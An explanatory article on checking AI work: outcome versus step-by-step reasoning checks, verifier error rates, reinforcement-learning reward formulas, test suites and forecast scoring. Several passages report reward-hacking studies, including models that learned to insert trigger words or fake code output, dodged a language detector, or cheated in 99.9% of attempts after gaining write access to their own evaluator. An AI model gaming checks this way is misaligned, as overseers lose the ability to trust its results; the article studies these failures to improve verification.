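# Checking an AI's reasoning, checking its results, and the limits of self-grading

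## Results, reasoning and graders: the basic terms

People judge the work of an AI system in two ways. They compare its result with something outside the system, such as an answer key, a test, a measurement or a later event, or they read the reasoning that led to the result and decide whether it is sound. Developers use both kinds of judgment to train models, and users need them when deciding whether to act on an answer. The judge can be a person, a computer program, another AI model or the model that did the work.

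### How a reasoning model answers

A language model writes text in small units called tokens, and each token it writes becomes part of the input it uses to compute the next one. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write at length before answering. This preliminary text is called the *reasoning trace*, or chain of thought, and in it the model may set out steps, try a method and drop it, or redo a calculation. The practice began as a prompting technique. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, researchers found in 2022 that language models did better on simple logic and arithmetic problems when the prompt included examples of written-out reasoning or just asked the model to think step by step. Starting with o1 in 2024, OpenAI and then other developers trained models to write such text without being asked.

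In a common training arrangement, the model attempts a problem many times, a program compares each final answer with a known one, and the training procedure makes the successful attempts more probable. The program checks only the answer, but training reinforces the whole attempt, including the trace, so it can reinforce poor reasoning that accompanied a correct answer. Whether the trace reflects what produced the answer (its *faithfulness*) is a separate question. Readers outside the large companies often cannot inspect the full trace. OpenAI has published no raw traces from its reasoning models since 2024, according to Quanta Magazine, and Google DeepMind and Anthropic have adopted the same policy.

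### One fraction, two checks

Suppose a model has to simplify 16/64. In its trace, it crosses out the 6 in both numbers and gets 1/4. The answer is right, but the method is invalid because cancelling means dividing the top and bottom by a common factor, and the 6s are only digits, worth six in 16 and sixty in 64. Applied to 13/39, the same rule crosses out the 3s and gives 1/9, when the correct value is 1/3.

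An *outcome check* is a verdict on the final result only, whatever reasoning led to it. A *process check* is a verdict on the reasoning, step by step or as a whole. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook-style treatment, writes both as rewards, for a problem *x*, a trace with steps *z*₁ to *z*ₜ and an answer *y*:

$$R_{\text{out}}(x,y)=\mathbf{1}\{\text{Verifier}(x,y)=\text{correct}\}$$

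$$R_{\text{proc}}=r_1+r_2+\dots+r_T$$

The outcome reward is 1 if the verifier accepts the answer and 0 if it does not; it does not use the trace *z*. The process reward is the sum of the step scores *r*₁, *r*₂, …, where each step is judged given the problem and the steps before it. In the 16/64 example, the outcome reward is 1, but a competent process check fails the trace at the step that crosses out the 6s, without testing the method on another fraction.

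An outcome check can also expose the bad rule, but only by trying it on other problems, and the result depends heavily on which ones are chosen. ProofWiki's *Anomalous Cancellation on 2-Digit Numbers/Examples* lists four two-digit fractions on which the rule works: 16/64, 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98. There are 360 proper fractions of this shape (two digits above and below, no zeros, the last digit of the top repeated as the first digit of the bottom), so the rule works on one in ninety. Testing it on a single fraction drawn at random from the 360 would almost certainly expose it. But the rule would get full marks on a test made up of those four, and also on a harder-looking test with longer numbers from the same families, since 166/664 and 1666/6664 also equal 1/4.

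Most shortcuts are harder to catch than that one. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026), a study of small models trained on mathematics, points out that rewarding only answers gives a model no guidance about its reasoning, so it can learn to exploit memorised patterns and surface cues. A model relying on a cue that gave the right answer on 95 problems in 100 would be rewarded for a long time before anyone noticed.

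Process checks take more work than outcome checks. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) gives the example of a compliance assistant that reaches a regulatory verdict in twelve steps of legal reasoning. An outcome check needs one label per case, for the verdict, while a process check needs one for each of the twelve steps, from a legal expert or a model trained to score steps. More labels also mean more chances for error, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes badly specified process rewards as easier to exploit than outcome rewards.

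A check can make two kinds of mistake. A *false positive* accepts bad work, and a *false negative* rejects good work. A program that compares answers character by character produces a false negative when it rejects "0.25" because the key has "1/4". So does a teacher who marks down a valid method because it is unfamiliar. The pass on 16/64 is correct as a judgment of the answer, 1/4, but as a judgment of the work it is a false positive. Researchers call this kind a *flawed positive*, meaning a correct final answer reached through invalid reasoning. It does no harm to someone who needs only this fraction, but it misleads anyone who plans to rely on the model for others.

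Human readers also miss flawed positives. In his foreword to Ekhad's *Automated Generation of Anomalous Cancellations* (2017), the mathematician Doron Zeilberger retells a story from Haim Shapira, who was teaching probability to engineering students when the answer to a problem came out as 16/64. Shapira crossed out the 6s to get 1/4, and nobody objected for more than a minute. This is only an anecdote, but the students all knew how to reduce a fraction. Presumably they didn't check the step because the answer was right.

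### Where the verdict comes from

A *verifier* is the program, person or model that issues the verdict. Its verdict is most useful when it comes from comparing the work with an *external reference*, which is something the model being checked did not produce and cannot alter. In *self-grading*, by contrast, a model judges its own work. Developers may use that verdict to revise an answer, select one of several or train the model further. The table ranks the possible sources of a verdict from most to least independent of the model.

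| Source of the verdict | How it would check that 16/64 = 1/4 | How the model's errors can still get in |
|---|---|---|
| The world | Fold a 64 cm string in four and measure one part: 16 cm | The model may have chosen what to measure |
| A program | Multiply crosswise: 16 × 4 = 64 × 1 | The model may have written the program, or the statement it tests |
| An answer key | Look up the entry for 16/64 | The key's author may have used a model to write it |
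| A person | Read the steps, or redo the sum | Fluent text and a right answer both lower the reader's guard |
| Another model | Generate a verdict from the text of the solution | Similar training produces similar mistakes |
| The same model | Generate a verdict on its own solution | Whatever caused the mistake can also cause the approval |

Neighbouring rows can swap places in a particular case. *Grading the Graders* (Yin, 2026) proposes a related scale that runs from a model's own declaration, through rules and known-correct answers, up to formal proof systems. It places a known-correct answer above a recomputation by program, because a program certifies only that a calculation comes out the same, which is little help if it was the wrong calculation. Yin built a checker for symbolic mathematics that passed all 42 of its own tests but then gave useless verdicts, because the language model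 being tested supplied the subproblems to check and supplied the wrong ones.

The wide gap in the table is between the person and the other model. An answer from a second language model is "external but not independent", in Yin's words, because the two models share the mechanism that generates their errors. Graders that tend to make mistakes on the same items have *correlated errors*, and adding more of them helps much less than one would expect from their number. A model can also reward the wrong quality. In *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026), researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, using OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to score its reasoning. They compared it with a model whose intermediate claims had been checked by a deterministic program. The model graded by GPT-4o-mini often wrote in a musing, self-questioning style. From their reading of the traces, the researchers suspect that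 GPT-4o-mini rewarded reasoning that sounded careful, with less regard for whether each claim was true. GPT-4o-mini is now an old and small grader.

Yin says explicitly that the scale does not measure how often a verdict is right. A good model will grade fractions better than a tired person. The scale is also unsettled. When Yin had language models classify verification schemes blind, they agreed fairly well with one another (a kappa of 0.77 to 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) but only moderately with Yin (0.43 to 0.55), and no independent human raters have tried it. The part worth keeping is the distinction between a verdict from outside the model and a verdict whose errors are unrelated to the model's.

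### Is checking easier than producing?

A popular argument is that these difficulties are manageable because checking work is easier than producing it. If so, a judge with less skill or less time than the producer can still supervise. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, gave this as a main reason for confidence in using AI to do safety research. The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law* (2025), counts this asymmetry among the most important ideas in AI now that training by reward works broadly.

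Sudoku is the standard example of a problem whose answer is easier to check than to find. Filling in a hard grid can take an hour. Checking it means confirming that the printed clues are unchanged and that each of the 27 groups (nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes) contains the digits 1 to 9. Factorisation is similar. Finding the factors of 8,051 by trial division means trying 22 primes before reaching 83, but checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. The difference in effort becomes enormous for numbers hundreds of digits long.

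Computer scientists have a formal version of the distinction between solving a problem and checking a solution. P is the class of problems that some algorithm can solve quickly. *The P vs NP problem*, a mathematician's explainer, describes NP as the class of problems whose solutions are easy to verify once found. Lance Fortnow's example, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), is a search through Facebook for 300 users who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying every group of 300, but a program can check any one group by looking up 44,850 pairs. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, which would mean that some problems are harder to solve than to check, though as of December 2026 no one has proved it. Machines can still find solutions even when finding them is harder than checking them.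 In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow admits that he had failed to imagine AI models finding proofs themselves within five years.

The argument depends on having a test for proposed solutions that is both quick and complete. NP contains, by definition, only problems with a quick test, so the conjecture that P and NP differ concerns only problems where checking is already easy. A complete test covers every requirement a solution must meet, as the sudoku test does. If the Facebook question is changed slightly, to whether *no* such group of 300 exists, nobody knows a quick test for the answer.

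Yin reports a small example of the same trouble. A problem asked for every value of a parameter that made a function's maximum equal 3, and the correct values were 0 and 2. The model proposed only 2, and substituting it back into the problem confirmed it. This check could not detect that 0 was missing, because it tested only the proposed answer.

Defenders of the argument can reasonably reply that the judge may send back any work that does not come with a proof or a test simple enough to follow. This works wherever such a proof or test exists. For other work, Leike appeals to ordinary experience, and his most quantitative example is peer review. He estimates that a paper for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, takes over 1,000 hours to write and about twelve to review, yet separate committees agree on whether to accept it 77% of the time. That figure is weaker evidence than it seems,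 because two committees that each accepted a quarter of papers at random would agree 62.5% of the time, and agreement does not show that either committee was right. Leike also names two exceptions, noting that flaws hidden on purpose may be much harder to find than accidental ones, and that code a reviewer dare not run may be easier to rewrite from scratch than to confirm as safe.

There is usually no quick and complete way to check an argument in prose. Take a legal memo concluding that a company may keep its customers' records for ten years. A reader can quickly confirm that the statute exists and that the quotation is accurate. Deciding whether "records" means the same thing in the statute as in the memo takes judgment, and competent lawyers may differ. The hardest thing to check is whether some other law contains an exception, because a memo that overlooked an exception looks the same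 as one written when no exception existed. To rule one out, the reader has to search the law independently, which is most of the work of writing the memo. Forecasts, diagnoses, policy proposals and research plans are all hard to check in this way to some degree, and the events that would settle several of them are years away.

How much trust an AI's work deserves depends on three questions. What can checks on results and checks on reasoning each establish? Can models grade reasoning, including their own, well enough to substitute for a missing reference? Without a reference, what can the people responsible for these systems rely on?

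## Checking results against answer keys, tests and events

During training, a model changes in response to thousands of a verifier's verdicts. A checking error that would otherwise give one user a wrong answer can train the model to give such answers regularly, so people who train models have closely studied how outcome checks fail.

### The training loop

Training in which a program checks each final answer goes by the name of *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. Developers often do it with a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, break one round of it into four steps:

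1. The model writes a group of *G* answers, *y*₁ to *y*_G, to the same problem *x*.
2. The verifier compares each answer with the reference and gives it a reward *r*, which is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.
3. The training program computes each answer's *advantage*, meaning how far its reward lies above or below the group's average, in standard deviations.
4. The program adjusts the model so that answers with a positive advantage become more probable and answers with a negative advantage become less so.

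The third step uses this formula, in which ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)+\epsilon}$$

The fourth step, in its simplest form, is

$$\Delta\theta=\eta\,\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}A_i\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)$$

Here θ is the model's parameters, η is the step size, and π is the probability that the model writes answer *y* to problem *x*. Moving the parameters along the gradient makes that answer more probable. The advantage determines whether they move in that direction or the opposite one, and how far.

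Suppose a model tries four times to simplify 16/64, and the verifier gives a reward of 1 to each answer that matches the key, "1/4", character for character, and 0 to any other answer. If two of the four answers match, the average reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5.

| Method in the attempt | Final answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divides top and bottom by 16 | 1/4 | 1 | +1 |
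| Crosses out the 6s | 1/4 | 1 | +1 |
| Divides 16 by 64 | 0.25 | 0 | −1 |
| Divides only the top by 4 | 1/16 | 0 | −1 |

The update promotes crossing out the 6s exactly as strongly as it promotes the valid method, and it discourages a correct decimal as strongly as a wrong answer, because the verdict *r* is the only information about an answer's quality that enters either formula. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, makes the general point that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including false positives.

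If all the answers in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. This happens when a problem is either so easy that every attempt succeeds or so hard that none does. In Rad and colleagues' analysis, the loop can therefore strengthen reasoning the model already produces occasionally, but it cannot reliably create a kind of reasoning the model never produces.

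### How often the checks err

Programs that match answers against a key mostly err by rejecting correct ones. In mathematics, according to Gupta and Joshi, rule-based checkers have a *precision* (the share of accepted answers that are correct) of at least 0.99, but an average *recall* (the share of correct answers that are accepted) of 0.86 to 0.93. On general-science questions, where a correct answer can take many more forms, recall drops to between 0.35 and 0.58.

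The mathematical figures come from *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), which tested three widely used checking programs on answers from a strong open model of the time. On one hard problem set, recall fell to 0.78. The researchers expect such errors to increase as models improve, because the programs misjudge answers to complex problems that only advanced models can solve.

Checkers often reject correct answers for trivial reasons. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, give the example of a checker that marks 12/36 wrong because the key has 1/3. One audit that Gupta and Joshi cite found that 38.5% of 226,000 rejected answers were correct. Another tested four configurations of common checkers on rewritten answers that were mathematically identical to the key. The strictest accepted 53.8% and the most lenient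 95.2%. The same audit found that one checker also gave false positives, accepting answers that were off by one whenever the correct value was 10,000 or more.

Unit tests, the usual check on code, tend to err the other way, by passing wrong programs. A unit test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the output with the expected one, so it misses any fault that the input doesn't trigger. A function that calls every year divisible by 4 a leap year passes tests on 2023 and 2024 but is wrong about 1900. When researchers gave HumanEval, a standard set of programming exercises, 80 times as many tests, models' measured success rates fell by as much as 29%. The tests in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects, also miss faults. An attacker that kept revising its attempts found wrong solutions that passed the tests for 28.5% of the tasks in a sample.

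Tests can also be too strict. The tests in SWE-bench come from the original human fixes, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that such tests may check for one particular change when other solutions would also work. Language models asked to repair weak tests overcorrected, and 61.9% of their new tests were defective and rejected the reference solution. Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether a verifier is too strict or too lenient depends on what it checks and who built it.

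### Combining the two error rates

A common summary of a verifier's quality is Youden's index, *J*:

$$J=1-\text{false positive rate}-\text{false negative rate}$$

The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts, and the false negative rate is the share of right answers that it rejects. A perfect verifier has a *J* of 1. A verifier that accepts answers at random has a *J* of 0, and one that accepts wrong answers at a higher rate than right ones has a negative *J*.

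Gupta and Joshi report false positive and false negative rates for two verifiers on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. A rule-based program had no false positives and 10.4% false negatives, so its *J* is 1 − 0 − 0.104 = 0.896. A language model had 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives, so its *J* is 1 − 0.336 − 0.162 = 0.502. With the language model as verifier, right answers earn an average reward of 0.838 and wrong answers earn 0.336. The difference between these averages is *J*, the signal available for training.

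The practical meaning of a *J* of 0.502 depends on how often the answers being checked are right. If 200 of 1,000 answers to hard problems are right, the language model accepts about 168 of them and about 269 of the 800 wrong ones, so only 38% of the answers it accepts are right. The rule-based program accepts about 179 of the 1,000, all of them right. If 800 of the 1,000 were right, and the language model's error rates and *J* stayed the same, 91% of the answers it accepted would be right. A verifier that looks dependable on easy problems can therefore be wrong in most of its approvals on hard ones, where people most want help with checking.

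For training, Rad and colleagues derive a simple law. Let *p* be the probability that the model's answer is wrong, and σ(*p*) the standard deviation of the rewards. If errors strike at random, *p* changes over time as

$$\dot p=-\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

Every quantity on the right except *J* is positive (for *p* between 0 and 1), so wrong answers die out if *J* is above zero and take over if it is below. At exactly zero, there is no tendency in either direction. Noise affects how fast the model learns but not where it ends up. Rad and colleagues trained a small model to write Python with artificially corrupted rewards, and its accuracy rose when *J* was above zero and fell when it was below, as predicted.

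The prediction about the model's final accuracy holds less well. Gupta and Joshi report that, in those same experiments, runs with a *J* of 0.3 finished at 16.0% accuracy when most errors were false negatives and 14.6% when most were false positives, compared with 20.8% with clean rewards. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* let two small models make more attempts per problem to test whether more computing power closes such gaps, but the gap in accuracy persisted.

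### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

The law assumes that errors are random, meaning that all right answers are equally likely to be marked wrong and all wrong answers are equally likely to be marked right. The model cannot learn to cause such errors. Training can still succeed when there are many of them. One model went from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500 even though researchers had flipped the rewards on 40% of the questions, which gives a *J* of only 0.2. With correct rewards it reached 75.9%. Another model in the same study collapsed when they flipped 30%, so tolerance differs between models.

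A *systematic* error depends on some property of the answer, such as its format or a particular word, and a model may learn to produce that property. Earning reward this way, without doing the task, is a form of *reward hacking*. Gupta and Joshi's main finding is that an error's harm depends less on how often it occurs than on whether the model can find and reproduce it.

The clearest evidence comes from Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained two models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which a program can always solve correctly, and introduced controlled faults into the verifier that graded the answers. One version accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly". The model began its solutions with "Certainly!", still did mostly sound arithmetic, and stopped improving at 64.3% accuracy, compared with 85.6% with a fault-free verifier.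 Another version accepted any answer containing "python". The model began writing imitation Python code followed by an invented output (−33.05 for the sum above, where the correct answer is 79.637), and its accuracy fell to 0.6%.

The two words had such different effects because of the behaviour that came with them. Egashira and colleagues measure this by the trigger's *conditional advantage*, *C*, which is the average advantage that answers containing the trigger would have had under a perfect verifier. *C* is positive if those answers tend to be better than average and negative if they tend to be worse. Triggers that were common at the start and had a negative *C* led to collapse. Those with a positive *C* usually led to a plateau, because once every answer contains the trigger, every answer earns a reward and the advantages fall to zero.

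The verifier's initial error rate was a poor predictor of how training turned out. Collapse could follow even when the verifier produced very few false positives at first. By contrast, Egashira and colleagues built a verifier that rejected every correct answer written in English. Nearly all correct answers were in English at the start, yet both models still learned to do the sums. One switched to Chinese, and the other filled its answers with repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Another test compared a verifier that accepted near misses on either side of the true value with one that accepted them on only one side. The one-sided verifier made fewer errors at first but did more damage, probably because it taught the models to give answers that were consistently too high or too low.

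The experimenters planted these errors. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, looked at the errors that a real test suite already contains. Zhang preregistered the study, fixing the main questions and the criteria for answering them before collecting the data. Zhang trained a small coding model on 250 short Python exercises from the MBPP collection. In one set of runs, the reward came from the original tests, about three per exercise. In the other, it came from a different, automatically generated set of about 105 per exercise. Everything else was the same.

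The leaky tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points, but on exercises the models had not trained on, the two sets of runs finished only 0.20 points apart. The upper confidence bound was 0.75 points, well below the 1.5 that Zhang had set in advance as the largest acceptable loss. Zhang also went through all 2,821 programs that had passed the original tests but failed the larger set, and found that about 48% were wrong and had still earned rewards. Many of the others had failed because of defects in the larger set. The wrong programs' share of the rewards did not grow during training, and the model had been making the same kinds of mistakes before training began.

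This fits the survey's finding. A likely reason is that the word "python" was rewarded on every problem, whereas a gap in one exercise's tests rewards only a certain mistake on that exercise, so there was no single habit to learn. However, the models were small (1 to 1.5 billion parameters) and the runs lasted 400 steps, and a stronger model might discover something more general. Unit tests offer no protection if the model can edit them. In another study in the survey, a model with write access to its own evaluator ended up cheating in 99.9% of attempts, while its true success rate was 1.2%.

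The survey's rule is also slightly circular. Gupta and Joshi call a false positive exploitable when the model can produce its trigger often enough to reinforce it, and with a real verifier, people mostly find out whether it can by training against that verifier. Conditional advantage could predict this, but computing it requires a perfect verifier, and anyone who had one would use it for the training. Zhang used a more modest method, sampling programs from the untrained model and checking on which exercises wrong ones passed. This predicted well where the false rewards would fall (a rank correlation of 0.80), but not how much harm they would do.

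### Passing the tests and being useful

Even a test suite without errors checks only what its writers thought to test. In software projects, maintainers make a fuller judgment when they review each proposed change (a *pull request*) and decide whether to merge it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has compared test results with this kind of review more than once. In its *June August 2025 Progress Report* (2025), an AI agent given a small set of real tasks often wrote code that passed all the tests but "very rarely passed manual review".

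The larger and newer comparison is METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 pull requests by AI models, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years before, and would have merged only 68% of them. To correct for these false negatives, METR divided the models' acceptance rates by that figure, so 34% becomes 50%. After this correction, the maintainers' acceptance rate was still about 24 percentage points below the pass rate on the automatic tests. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

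Some of the objections were about style or the project's conventions, which a user might not care about. In more serious cases, the change broke other code or did not solve the problem it was meant to solve. METR cautions that the models had one attempt and no feedback, while human developers usually revise their work after a review, and that better instructions might resolve many of the complaints.

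The models in that study date from 2024 and 2025, and the benchmark is now nearly solved. Vals AI, which has archived it, lists Claude Opus 5 as solving 97 to 98% of the tasks that would take a person less than an hour. More recent evidence suggests the gap has not closed. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Barnett (2026) followed 6,774 pull requests by AI agents that had been merged into popular open-source projects, along with 5,044 human ones from the same projects and period. The agents' changes had 1.62 times the odds of needing a later fix. These changes had passed human review as well as any tests, and some faults appeared only afterwards. In about 70% of cases the same agent supplied the fix, so the burden on the projects may have been modest.

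*Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%* (Faisal, November 2026) reports on SWE-CoWork, a benchmark set in a simulated software company where 26 simulated colleagues hold scattered and sometimes conflicting requirements. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra passed about 63% of the tests that show whether a change works, but fully completed fewer than 8% of their assignments, which is the more relevant figure for users who need the whole job done. The gap may partly arise because completing an assignment means meeting every requirement. If a model has a 63% chance of meeting each of six independent requirements, it will meet all six about 6% of the time.

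### Forecasts and later events

Forecasting is attractive as an outcome check because neither a model nor its developers can change a past event, such as whether it rained on Tuesday. With a test, the developers can write it badly, or a model with the wrong permissions can edit it. A forecaster gives a probability in advance, then waits to see whether the event happens.

The usual measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For *N* yes-or-no questions, with forecast probabilities *p* and outcomes *o* (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), it is

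$$\text{Brier score}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-o_i)^2$$

Lower is better. Zero is perfect, and someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25.

Suppose two forecasters estimate the chance that a central bank will cut interest rates next month. Anna says 80% and Ben says 60%. If the bank cuts, Anna scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and Ben scores 0.16, where lower is better. If it does not, Anna scores 0.64 and Ben scores 0.36. Now suppose Ben is right, and the bank cuts six times in ten in situations like this one. Anna's average score is then 0.6 × 0.04 + 0.4 × 0.64 = 0.28, and Ben's is 0.24. Ben is the better forecaster, but Anna has a 60% chance of beating him on any single question.

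In general, if the true probability is *q*, the expected score of a forecast *p* is

$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2=(p-q)^2+q(1-q)$$

The term (*p* − *q*)² is the forecaster's own error. It is smallest when the forecast equals the true probability, so nobody gains on average by exaggerating. The term *q*(1 − *q*) is luck, which skill can't reduce. In the example, luck accounts for 0.24 of Anna's 0.28. It takes a long record to tell error from luck. Over ten independent questions of this kind, Anna would still come out ahead about one time in six, and over a hundred, less than one time in fifty. The questions have to be independent, and a hundred forecasts about the same election are not, because one surprise can upset them all.

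A single resolved forecast is even weaker evidence about the reasoning behind it, because the score depends only on the probability and the outcome. Anna may have arrived at 80% by mistaking last year's inflation figures for this year's, and she still scores 0.04 if the bank cuts rates. Ben may have weighed the evidence well and scored poorly because the unlikely outcome occurred. A long record of good scores is evidence that a forecaster's methods work on questions of that kind, but it does not show which of the arguments were sound. The record can also mislead if the forecaster chose the questions, because it is easy to score well on events that are nearly certain.

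The main drawback is waiting for the outcome. To avoid the wait, researchers can ask a model about events that have already happened and tell it to answer as if the date were earlier. The model still cannot change the outcome, but it may already know it. Its training data may include later news reports, or a search tool may return a page that was updated after the event. The wording of a question can also give the answer away, since people often write a question about an event because it happened.

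A small amount of this leakage can improve a score substantially. Suppose a model with no forecasting skill answers 50% to every question except the one in five whose outcome it has seen, which it answers correctly with certainty. Its Brier score is 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.20. To get the same score without leaked answers, a forecaster would have to separate the questions into those with about a 72% chance and those with about a 28% chance, and be right about the odds each time, so the score alone cannot distinguish leakage from skill.

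Researchers can reduce the problem by using only events from after the model's training data ends and cutting off access to later documents. The surest method is to record the forecasts before anyone knows the outcomes, but then researchers have to wait to score them. For a question about next month, the wait is short. A forecast about 2035 can't be scored until 2035, so anyone who has to act on it sooner must judge it by its reasoning.

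## Scoring reasoning step by step

An outcome check doesn't show how often a correct answer came from a faulty argument. *FAPO* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured this for three open language models on a large set of mathematics problems. A stronger model, Qwen3-32B, read the solutions that ended in the right answer and looked for invalid steps. Between 20% and 40% of these solutions were flawed positives, meaning that they reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. Some relied on a guess, and others skipped the difficult part of the argument.

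These figures are estimates because the judge, Qwen3-32B, was a model. On solutions that people had labelled, 85% of those it flagged were flawed, and it found 91% of the flawed ones. If it did as well here, the true shares would be only slightly lower.

Ding and colleagues also studied how the share of flawed positives changes as a model learns, and their two methods gave different answers. They first simulated learning by sorting problems by how often a model solved them, treating a low success rate as an early stage. Flawed positives were common at low success rates and much rarer at high ones. But this compares hard problems with easy ones rather than following one model over time. When they followed a model through training, its accuracy rose steadily while flawed positives stayed at around 30% of its correct answers.

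Flawed positives help early in training, because a model learns nothing from a problem if every attempt fails, and a shortcut to the right answer at least earns a reward. Once the model can solve the problem properly, the shortcut still earns as much as the sound solution, so training keeps reinforcing both. In a trial run that treated flawed positives as failures, the model improved more slowly at first but performed much better by the end.

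The method that gives *FAPO* its name uses a milder penalty. A sound solution earns 1, a flawed positive 0 and a wrong answer −1. If a fraction α of the attempts in a group are sound and a fraction β are wrong, the average reward is α − β. When wrong answers outnumber sound ones, a flawed positive scores above that average, so training promotes it. Once sound solutions outnumber wrong answers, it scores below the average and training discourages it, with no schedule needed for the switch. For example, the average is −0.5 in a group of eight with one sound solution, two flawed and five wrong, and +0.5 in a group with five sound, two flawed and one wrong.

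With this reward, a 32-billion-parameter model scored 42.4% on the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics competition for American secondary-school students, compared with 38.9% under the ordinary reward. The share of correct AIME answers that the judge marked as flawed positives fell from 15.5% to 7.1%. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, that share fell only from 45.7% to 42.0%, perhaps because guessing is easier with four options. Ding and colleagues also read 20 solutions with correct answers per model on each of three tests. They found flaws in 15 of 60 under the ordinary reward and 9 of 60 under the new one, which is also a drop, but the sample is too small to say much about its size.

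### How a step scorer works

To reward sound reasoning, developers usually use a *process reward model*, which is trained to score each step of a solution. It learns from solutions in which each step has been labelled, either by people or by sampling.

Human annotators typically look for the first serious mistake. *AutoPRM* (2024) describes a procedure in which they read the problem, a standard solution and the model's solution, then mark the first step that is incorrect or that makes the right answer unreachable unless the model revises it. Every earlier step counts as correct and every later step as incorrect.

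Sampling replaces the annotators with an answer key. From the end of step *t*, a model writes *K* different continuations, and the label is the fraction that reach the known answer *a**:

$$c_t=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbf{1}\{a_k=a^*\}$$

This method takes little effort, but it measures whether a step leads to the right answer, not whether the step is valid. If a model crosses out the 6s in 16/64, it gets 1/4, which is correct, so nearly every continuation ends in 1/4 and the invalid step gets a label close to 1. The label also depends on the model that writes the continuations, since a strong model may reach the right answer despite a bad step, while a weak one may make mistakes after a good step. The label is also noisy. With eight continuations and a true success rate of one half, its standard error is about 0.18.

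*AutoPSV* (2024) avoids repeated sampling by training a scorer only on final answers. The scorer learns to estimate the chance that a partial solution will lead to a correct answer. The method marks an error at the first step where this estimate drops by more than a set threshold.

With either kind of label, training resembles ordinary classification. *Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier* (2024) reads the score *r*ₜ at the last token of each step and trains on all the steps of a solution at once. A standard loss for this is

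$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[c_t\log r_t+(1-c_t)\log(1-r_t)\big]$$

The value of *c*ₜ is 0 or 1 for a human label and a fraction for a sampled label, where the loss is smallest when the score equals that fraction. Some newer scorers, such as GenPRM, write a critique of the step before giving a verdict, which *PRO-Step* (2026) describes as richer feedback than a number alone.

### Early results and later ones

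Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) first compared the two kinds of feedback in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, using grade-school problems from a collection called GSM8K. They trained some models with feedback on final answers and others with human judgments of each step, then counted wrong answers and, separately, correct answers with mistakes in the reasoning. Feedback on answers was enough to get few wrong answers, and it needed far fewer labels. Getting few reasoning errors required feedback on steps, or a learned scorer that approximated it. Their best systems reduced wrong answers from the previous record of 16.8% to 12.7%, and reasoning errors among correct answers from 14.0% to 3.4%.

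About six months later, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI used the harder MATH collection of competition problems and about 800,000 human step labels. In their main test, which OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) summarises, a model wrote many solutions to each problem, a scorer ranked them, and the researchers checked whether the top-ranked solution had the right answer. With 1,860 solutions per problem, the scorer trained on steps picked a correct one 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for a scorer trained on final answers. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) reports this as an improvement of roughly 8%. The gap widened as the number of solutions grew.

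OpenAI argued that step labels also make a model safer, because they reward reasoning that people have endorsed. It cautioned that the results might not hold outside mathematics. A limit that turned out to matter more was that OpenAI used the scorer only to choose among finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them.

*Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) reports that, in a 2024 study, step scorers typically failed on mathematics harder than GSM8K and MATH, and did worse than general language models prompted to criticise each step. Ding and colleagues tested models on ProcessBench, a benchmark of solutions in which people have marked the first error. A dedicated 72-billion-parameter step scorer achieved 76.8, while Qwen3-32B, a general model that reasons before it answers, achieved 82.0. A 4-billion-parameter model that they trained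 to find errors, using Qwen3-32B's labels, reached 83.3. Error-finding has improved, mostly through models that write an argument about the solution before judging it.

### The arithmetic of long chains

To rank or reward whole solutions, a developer must combine the step scores into one number. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) multiplies them, treating each as the probability that the step contains no error. Another common choice is the minimum, which gives a solution the score of its worst step. A third is to use only the last score, which suits scorers that estimate the chance of eventual success, because the last estimate already reflects the earlier steps.

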